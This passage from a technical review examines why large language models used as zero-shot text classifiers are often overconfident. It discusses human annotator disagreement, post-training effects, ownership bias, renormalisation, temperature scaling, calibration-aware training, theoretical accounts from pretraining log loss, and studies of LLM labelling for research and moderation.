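If a classifier gives "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 when readers split 70 to 30, its distance from the readers' split is 0.2. The oracle, which matches that split exactly, has a distance of zero. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, so a low ECE does not show that a classifier can identify texts on which readers disagree.

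*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is correct. If each of 100 independent judges has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is almost certainly right, even though about 30 judges will disagree with it. The objection is strong for tasks where the label depends on a fact, such as whether a document supports a claim. It is weaker for judging the tone of a review, where the correct label may depend only on how people read it.

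People can also disagree without being unsure themselves. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators rated their own confidence on a six-point scale while judging entailment. They were less confident on items that divided them, but still fairly confident, so many apparently held opposing views with conviction. A prompt that asks a model only for its "confidence" doesn't specify whether the user wants the probability that most readers would choose the label or the share of readers who would.

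Current models' confidence contains some information about human disagreement. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, without examples or reasoning. In one dataset, five people had labelled each sentence as factual, the writer's opinion or mixed. When a model chose "factual" or "opinion", a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for the same label. This trend did not appear for "mixed", where one would most expect people to disagree.

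Wang and Li also found that the full set of probabilities was closer to the human votes than the single chosen label, for all three models on two datasets. This is weaker evidence, because a single label amounts to 100% confidence, and almost any probabilities spread across the labels would be closer to a divided vote.

In emotion classification, the spread of a model's answers correlates only weakly with the spread of human annotators' answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose among 28 labels for each of 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for all four models, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the dataset. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the human spread is a rough estimate.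 This limits any correlation, but RoBERTa faced the same limit. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the zero-shot models, because their scores came from sampling and RoBERTa's came from its probabilities.

Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions and is avoidable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label the same texts using the same written rules. On the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed most, when two coders agreed on a text, the models matched the third about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the models matched the third 66% of the time. A classifier that reported 89% confidence on both kinds of text would be overconfident by 23 points on texts where the two coders disagreed, if accuracy is measured against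 one person's labels.

For one task on which the coders had often disagreed, Nakamura and colleagues then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, although two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

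## Experiments on what makes models overconfident

Measurements like Cook and Song's show how overconfident a model is, but not why. To find causes, researchers change one thing, such as the model's training, the chat format or the words it may output, and see whether the model's confidence changes.

### Before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured the calibration of Anthropic's pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions when the prompt labelled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Classifiers whose label set includes "other" may have the same problem.

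They also tested versions of these models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the outputs. These versions looked very poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a similar comparison for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The pre-trained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

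Post-trained models usually run in a chat format, which marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Comparing them with pre-trained (base) models can therefore mix up the effects of training and format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by also running post-trained models on the plain prompt they gave the base models. The table shows the results on MMLU.

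| Model | Base: accuracy (%) | Base: ECE | Post-trained, plain prompt: ECE | Post-trained, chat: ECE | Post-trained, chat: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1 |
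| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose too, which on its own would have reduced overconfidence, so confidence must have risen by more. Gemma 3 4B's ECE in the chat format is about the same as its error rate, as if it had reported 100% for every answer. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but values this high only make sense for the chosen option.)

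These are exam questions, but there is similar evidence from text classification. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on tasks including AG News, a dataset of news topics. For four of the models, the ECE on AG News was over 90% of the error rate, so they were nearly always close to certain. The exception, GLM-4 9B, had an ECE of 0.086 and an error rate of 0.138. Its ECE on three other classification tasks was between 0.016 and 0.037, so a model can follow instructions and still be well calibrated.

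### Which kind of training raises confidence

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce correct answers. GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning, has the model produce several answers and makes those that score above average more probable. DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. SFT reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less reliable.

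Their explanation is that SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to maximise reward. Suppose 70 of 100 similar reviews are positive, and a model gets one point for each correct label. If it answers "positive" at random 70% of the time, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per review. If it always answers "positive", it averages 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "positive" towards 1, although the model still mislabels 30 of the 100 reviews. DPO depends only on how much more probable the preferred answer has become relative to the rejected one, so it doesn't keep the probabilities realistic either.

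The experiment supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that SFT is always harmless. The model was fine-tuned on labelled examples from the same seven tasks it was tested on, whereas ordinary instruction tuning is much less specific. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through post-training and found that their probabilities became more extreme at every stage, including SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning had the largest effects, multiplying confident errors by up to 13.7.

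Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, also seems to make models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models had ECEs above 0.3 on mathematics before this training, and their confidence rose further during it. But the result depends on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, while its confidence after reasoning was the best guide to which answers were reliable. A classifier that reads label probabilities without letting the model reason uses the less reliable measure of confidence.

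Reward can also change how much confidence a model expresses in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers that expressed certainty 0.82, and answers that expressed doubt −1.86. A model trained on these scores would learn to avoid hedging, though not necessarily to add "I'm certain". According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident answers, whether or not the answers are right.

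### Answers presented as the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a language model has no explicit way to distinguish the words it wrote from the rest of its input. The chat format supplies that information. To test whether this information affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

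Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 15.8 percentage points with P(True) (the probability of "true" when the model judges the answer), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points on a seven-step verbal scale. On the verbal scale, the difference ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the three measures, in the same order, were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

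Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, should have the opposite effect and raise confidence in the user's answers. The prompts for stated percentages also differed in wording, since one used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole difference in those percentages.

The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so three out of four of the model's "own" answers were wrong, and most were not answers it would have chosen. This matters for their claim that the user's turn gives better calibration. When only a quarter of the answers are right and confidence is too high, almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE. The same change could make a sentiment classifier that is right 95% of the time underconfident.

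The bias also appeared in tests without a fixed list of options, which the paper says used the models' own answers. On an open-ended version of MMLU, the average difference was 7.5 points with P(True) and 19.6 points on the verbal scale. Forcing wrong answers on the models therefore does not fully explain the bias. Nobody appears to have measured it for text classification.

The remedy requires no retraining. After the model labels a review, the user starts a new prompt, gives the review and the label together as user input, and asks how likely the label is to be right. This takes a second run per text, and the lower confidence won't necessarily separate right labels from wrong ones any better. In the original tests, the models' confidence generally did not differ clearly between correct and incorrect answers.

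### Ignoring words outside the label set

In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) argue that rescaling the probabilities of the permitted labels while ignoring every other word makes a classifier overconfident. They call this effect renormalisation bias.

Suppose a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.02 and "sadness" 0.001, and these are the only permitted labels. Dividing each probability by their sum gives 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's confidence in "joy" is then 95%, although the two labels together had only 2.1% of the original probability.

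The division doesn't change the ratio between the labels, so "joy" is still 20 times as probable as "sadness". Whether 95% is too high depends on which label the discarded words supported. Suppose words similar in meaning to "joy" had a total probability of 0.80 and words similar to "sadness" had 0.04. Adding these to the labels' own probabilities gives 0.82 and 0.041, which is again 95% for "joy". If the totals were 0.50 and 0.40, "joy" should have had only 56%, and the classifier is badly overconfident. If they were 0.90 and 0.01, "joy" should have had 99%, and the classifier is slightly underconfident.

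In Badhe and colleagues' example, the model would call a text "thrilling" but has to choose between "joy" and "sadness". "Thrilling" supports "joy", so ignoring it would, if anything, make the classifier underconfident. Ignoring words outside the label set would cause overconfidence only if those words favoured another label or if none of the labels fitted. Holtzman and colleagues described the same competition between synonyms, but in relation to accuracy rather than confidence.

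Badhe and colleagues' remedy, Semantic Softmax, shares out the probability of the 50 most probable words among the labels. A word $v$ counts towards a label $l$ from the label set $\mathcal{L}$ according to how similar the model's internal vectors $\mathbf{E}$ for the two are:

$$w(v, l) = \max\left(0, \cos(\mathbf{E}_v, \mathbf{E}_l) - \tau\right)$$

$$P_{\text{sem}}(l \mid x) = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\, w(v, l)}{\sum_{l' \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_v P(v)\, w(v, l')}$$

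A word's weight is its cosine similarity to the label minus the threshold $\tau$ of 0.8, so the label itself has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose "joy" has a probability of 0.02 and "sadness" 0.001, which gives 95% confidence in "joy". Suppose also that "happy" has a probability of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.85 to "joy", and "sorrow" has a probability of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.86 to "sadness". "Joy" then scores 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.019 and "sadness" scores 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.0122, so confidence in "joy" falls to 61%.

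On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.574 to 0.069 and raised its macro F1 from 0.229 to 0.267. On ambiguous items from Civil Comments, a dataset of comments rated for toxicity, ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for the same model and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi-4-mini. The predicted toxicity score for one comment, "I would just mute this troll", fell from 0.94 to 0.72, while human raters gave it 0.70.

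I doubt that these gains come mainly from recovered synonyms. Badhe and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, and the ECE stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 with $\tau$ at 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. Presumably almost no synonyms were similar enough to count at those thresholds, in which case the formula reduces to roughly the ordinary calculation. Yet the ordinary calculation had an ECE of at least 0.395 in the main results. They don't say which model and texts they used to compare thresholds, so the figures may not be comparable, but the difference needs explaining. The ECE was lowest with $\tau$ at 0.8, but finding the best threshold for a new task would require labelled texts.

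Other evidence suggests that models can be very overconfident even when restricting them to the permitted answers discards almost none of their probability. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, two open models chose among options with letter codes. The median probability on the permitted codes was essentially 100% for Gemma-4-E4B and 99.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet Gemma's average confidence on multiple-option questions was 93.6%, with an accuracy of 72.8%. Discarding the probability on other words can't explain that gap. Restricting the output even has an advantage, since Xie and colleagues found that renormalised probabilities picked out errors better than raw ones.

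Renormalisation bias may matter more when a prompt doesn't list the labels. Badhe and colleagues tested only two small models, with 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their method also needs the model's internal vectors, which users of commercial models generally can't get.

### Lowering confidence with a temperature

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which raises every label's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results:

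$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two labels and $T = 2.5$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.75 becomes 0.61. The most probable label stays the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. The user labels some texts by hand and chooses the $T$ that fits them best. Because $T$ is the only number to estimate, a few hundred texts should often be enough.

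Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to $T = 2.5$ largely corrected their RLHF models' calibration on three evaluations. This suggests that the training had mostly inflated the models' confidence, which still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

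Judging by Michael and colleagues' results, confidence should be lowered on hard texts and raised on easy ones, but a single temperature can't do both. If "sent back" leads a classifier to mislabel the kettle review, temperature scaling will lower its confidence in that label, but also in the label of a correctly classified complaint. Temperature scaling also can't distinguish between texts whose recorded confidence is exactly 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

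A higher sampling temperature does not make a model hedge more in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models expressed certainty more often than doubt even at the maximum setting.

Later methods try to avoid these limits. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, and report that this improves calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) needs no labelled data because it uses a base model's better-calibrated confidence as a guide. The guide need not be the base model that the developer started from. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the ECE of GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. This method depends on the quality of the guide and requires running a second model.

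### Training for calibrated confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training harms calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration. Developers could make calibration part of training. The supervised fine-tuning run in *Know When You're Wrong* did this indirectly, as a last step after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions, because training on the dataset's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. This repair requires access to the model's weights and known answers for the tasks, so the model is no longer a zero-shot classifier for them.

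Another approach keeps reinforcement learning and changes the reward. The model states a confidence $c$ along with its answer, and loses points if the confidence doesn't fit the outcome $o$ (1 or 0). A simple version subtracts the same squared difference as in the Brier score:

$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it always states 100%, its expected reward is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If it states 70%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, so the expected reward is 0.49. No other stated confidence gives a higher expected reward. If the reward depended only on correctness, the stated confidence would not affect it.

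RLCR, a 2025 method, rewards a model for correct answers and for calibrated confidence stated after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) adds a confidence statement before reasoning, which a user could use to decide whether a text is worth a long answer. The target for this earlier statement is the share of the model's attempts at the same question that are right, while the target for the later one is whether the particular answer is right. If the model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the target is 0.6 before every attempt, and 1 or 0 after each one.

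*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods that optimise accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduce performance, and proposes separating the two objectives. Most of this research uses problems with checkable answers. To train a model to classify the tone of a review, a developer would first have to decide whose labels the model is rewarded for matching, and a model trained on majority labels would learn to predict the majority label, not how much readers disagree.

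Jev, TypeSafe AI's commercial classifier, is the clearest example of a product sold on calibrated confidence. The company describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated and calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but outsiders can measure only the result. In Cook and Song's test, Jev had an ECE of 0.086, compared with 0.053 for the open-weight configuration with the lowest ECE, which used Qwen 3.5 9B. That configuration was the best of several hundred combinations of model and method, so some of its lead may be luck. With the milder length normalisation, Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.107.

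*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports expected calibration error (ECE) on 22 datasets where Jev chose among several options. The ECE was 0.028 with all answers pooled and 0.061 as an average over datasets. The pooled figure is misleadingly low because three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and most overconfident where its accuracy was low. On Emotion, which has noisy labels derived from hashtags, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.279.

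Across the 33 datasets with a choice or yes-or-no question, Jev's average ECE was 0.074. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose open model, averaged 0.075, and Gemma-4-E4B averaged 0.184. Special training for calibration therefore doesn't seem necessary to match Jev's average, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly how training produced either Jev's or Qwen's confidence.

Jev's calibration also depends on how the user poses the task. When asked separately about each of many labels, most of them rare, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't use the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions in GoEmotions. Choosing a separate threshold for each label on 1,000 labelled examples raised its macro F1 on this dataset from 0.243 to 0.353.

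## What theory predicts

Developers replace their models so often that experiments on any one of them soon go out of date. A theory based on how models are trained could also apply to the next generation. Two such theories start from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. One concerns which answers the model favours, and the other whether its probabilities match how often it is right.

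### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model does better when the task, the input and the correct output are common in text. They expect this even for tasks with one definite answer, where frequency shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on puzzles such as shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is no easier to decode than a shift of 2, but it is about 60 times as common in web text because internet forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift.

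The probability of the correct answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and 13% of improbable strings of words. It often replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, so that "a bridge of their owl" became "a bridge of their own". The probability of the input usually had less effect, except when the task required factual recall. GPT-4 gave the correct birthdays for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures in the test, but only 23% of the least mentioned.

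Rare tasks may also be harder, but one experiment controlled for this well. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

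Both models are long out of date. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated many of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better than earlier models but still had the same kinds of difficulty with rare tasks and answers. There seems to be no similar test of models from 2026.

### Label bias from Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why models favour common outputs. For a text $x$ and a label $y$, it gives

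$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the label before the model is given the text, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the text given the label. Suppose a text is twice as likely under a rare label as under a common one, but the common label has a prior probability of 0.8 and the rare one 0.2. The common label scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the rare one 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing each score by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33, so the model picks the common label with a confidence of 0.67, even though the text is more likely under the rare one.

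The model's 67% confidence in the common label is correct if that label applies to 80% of the user's texts. It is too high if the model starts out treating the label as four times as probable only because its name is a common word. If the two labels apply equally often in the user's data, only a third of such texts should get the common label. The model is then 67% confident but right 33% of the time, so its preference for common words has caused both wrong labels and overconfidence. Dividing each label's score by its score for an empty text, as Zhao and colleagues did, would correct both errors in this example, provided that the empty text gets scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

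Strong evidence in the text outweighs the preference. If a text is 100 times as likely under the rare label, the model picks that label with a confidence of 0.96. Label bias should therefore mostly affect ambiguous texts. Wang and Song's results with famous names show the same pattern, since the models used memorized information about a namesake only when the text left the label unclear.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that a model carries it out. They expect the initial preference to matter most when the model has learned a task badly. For example, GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message. This suggests that label bias in classification will be worse with a researcher's own unusual categories than with "positive" and "negative".

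### What text frequency leaves out

This theory explains well why GPT-3 prefers common label names. It also explains why models tend to accept familiar statements as entailed, as McKenna and colleagues found. However, when they swapped the names in statements, GPT-3.5 recognised fewer entailments with random common names than with random rare ones, the opposite of what the frequency of the names would predict. The frequency of whole statements explains this result better, because a familiar name in an unfamiliar statement may lead the model to draw on other facts associated with that name.

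Text frequency does not explain why models prefer certain option letters. If it did, models trained on the same data should prefer the same letter, but Zheng and colleagues found that the preferred letter varied even among models that differed only in size. Text frequency also can't explain why models are more confident in an answer when the chat format marks it as their own, since the words are the same and the format comes from post-training. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for future work, arguing that pre-training is much longer and probably shapes a model more.

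The theory is also better at predicting that wording will matter than how it will matter. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-4 would apply the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit more accurately when the prompt mentioned temperatures. But accuracy also rose when they added an opening sentence that contained no new information, and they had no specific explanation for this.

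### Why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities

Pre-training minimises log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that "positive" follows 70 out of 100 similar reviews on a website and "negative" follows the other 30. If the model gives "positive" a probability of $q$ each time, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

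The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$, because each of the 30 confident errors adds much more to the loss. A model therefore minimises log loss by reporting the true frequencies.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that real training should produce a model close to calibrated. If the outputs a model rates above some probability threshold have too high a total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor below one and rescaling the rest would reduce the loss. Training should find such a simple improvement, so a pre-trained model shouldn't have this fault for long. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it guarantees less than a low expected calibration error (ECE) would.

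Calibrated token probabilities aren't enough to make a model useful. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produced gibberish. Users need calibrated confidence in the meaning of an answer, and a model can word the same meaning in many ways.

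Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to meanings. They add up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Suppose that when a model is 70% confident in such a group of answers, it is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its loss by making every answer in the group slightly less probable in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

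The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. To make this improvement, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. It can plausibly do so when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer depends on the steps of a long calculation. They therefore predict that pre-trained models will be well calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily after step-by-step reasoning or reinforcement learning.

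They tested these predictions in over 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer, and measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. When pre-trained models reasoned through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most frequent answer was nearly always right, but if 30 of 50 attempts reach the same answer, for example, the measured confidence is only 60%.

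### Where the argument stops

By this argument, a model's probabilities should match the text it was trained on, which can differ from the truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth, because it counts anything that the source of the documents contains as a fact. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most web pages repeat a misconception, a model that predicts web pages well will be confident in the wrong answer.

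A zero-shot prompt takes the model further from its training text. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.75 after the kettle review and the word "Sentiment:". If the theory holds, "positive" should follow in about 75% of web pages with similar reviews and the same ending. Few such pages exist, and the people who wrote them didn't use the researcher's definition of "positive". Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts among the causes of error, and Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory requires prompts reasonably like the training text. All of Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts contained five solved examples, so they didn't test zero-shot answers.

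Earlier experiments are consistent with this limit. A "none of the above" option worsened the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' pre-trained models, and GPT-3, which had no post-training, needed a corrected threshold to classify film reviews well.

A model can also be well calibrated while relying on a shortcut. Suppose 90% of reviews that mention "sent back" are negative, and a model gives each of them a 0.9 probability of being negative. It is perfectly calibrated on these reviews, but it mislabels the kettle review with 90% confidence. On a challenge set containing only positive reviews with this phrase, it would be 90% confident and always wrong. Using the rest of the review would lower the model's log loss, but the theory guarantees only that training makes the improvements that are easy to learn. The same applies to the single-word correlations in Gardner and colleagues' competency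 problems.

Even perfect calibration does not prevent false statements. Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The share of these facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of the probability of facts that don't appear at all. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen statements. Most of the unseen statements it generates will be false, because the training data doesn't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result doesn't give an error rate for sentiment, where the wording of a review is evidence for its label.

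Later training may also optimise something other than log loss, as DPO and reinforcement learning do. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the pre-trained and supervised fine-tuned versions, which were trained only on log loss.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that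 contained falsehoods.

They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which would fit a threshold of two-thirds). A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

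Kalai and colleagues argue that letting models search for answers doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the same grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They accept that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because some errors are more serious than others. They also accept that their framework doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context missing from the prompt. This second limit matters for classification, where a label often depends on definitions that the user hasn't written down.

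A more basic weakness is that the paper's evidence consists of how benchmarks are scored. The paper didn't train models under different grading rules to see whether guessing changed. Its argument explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it reports 95% confidence, because ordinary grading doesn't score confidence. A classifier that must choose a label can't abstain, so its overconfidence needs another explanation, such as reinforcement learning pushing probabilities towards 1.

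The argument applies more directly when a prompt allows "unclear" as a label. Wang and Song's promise of a bonus for every specific label increased unsupported answers, as one would expect if models respond to incentives. Their warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place also increased unsupported answers, though it should have discouraged guessing. The warning didn't say that abstaining was safe, so it doesn't fairly test explicit thresholds, but it suggests that stating a penalty won't always reduce guessing.

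### Predictions that would tell the accounts apart

Text frequency and post-training can both make a classifier overconfident, but they should affect different labels. The table continues the Bayes example, in which the common label has a prior probability of 0.8 and the user's texts are split evenly between the two labels.

| Evidence in the text | Label chosen | Confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
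| Favours the common label 2 to 1 | Common | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Favours the rare label 2 to 1 | Common | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Favours the rare label 8 to 1 | Rare | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A model that initially prefers the common label is overconfident when it chooses that label and underconfident when it chooses the rare one. If post-training only pushes all probabilities towards 0 or 1, the model should be overconfident whichever label it chooses. A researcher with a few hundred labelled texts could tell these causes apart by measuring calibration separately for each chosen label. Dividing the probabilities by the initial preference removes its effect, while a higher temperature reduces the overconfidence from post-training.

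Comparing a pre-trained model with its post-trained version on the same zero-shot prompt would also help. A bias towards common label names should be present before post-training. General overconfidence should appear only after post-training if post-training causes it, but should be present in the pre-trained model if the unfamiliar prompt causes it. In that case, more familiar wording should also improve the pre-trained model's calibration.

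A researcher could test whether a task's frequency in text affects classification by asking a model for star ratings on the usual scale and on a reversed one, where one star is best. The reversed scale is no more complicated, but it is much rarer in text. If frequency matters, the model should be less accurate on the reversed scale, and its errors should follow the usual meaning of the stars.

Testing the argument about grading requires a training experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same texts. One copy would receive no credit for answering "unclear", and the other would be penalised for wrong labels according to a stated threshold. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the second copy should choose "unclear" more often on new texts, especially those on which readers disagree.

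## Studies of zero-shot labelling in research and content moderation

Tests with edited texts or prompts measure only how often a fault leads to a wrong label. Studies of real labelling work can measure how the labels affect a researcher's conclusions or a platform's decisions to remove posts. These studies also use the categories that researchers and moderators need, such as whether a tweet presents content moderation as a problem or a solution, which are less clear-cut than "positive" and "negative".

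### ChatGPT and crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an early success that encouraged many researchers to use zero-shot labelling. The study gave ChatGPT and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging a text's relevance, its topic and which side it took. Measured against labels from trained students, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

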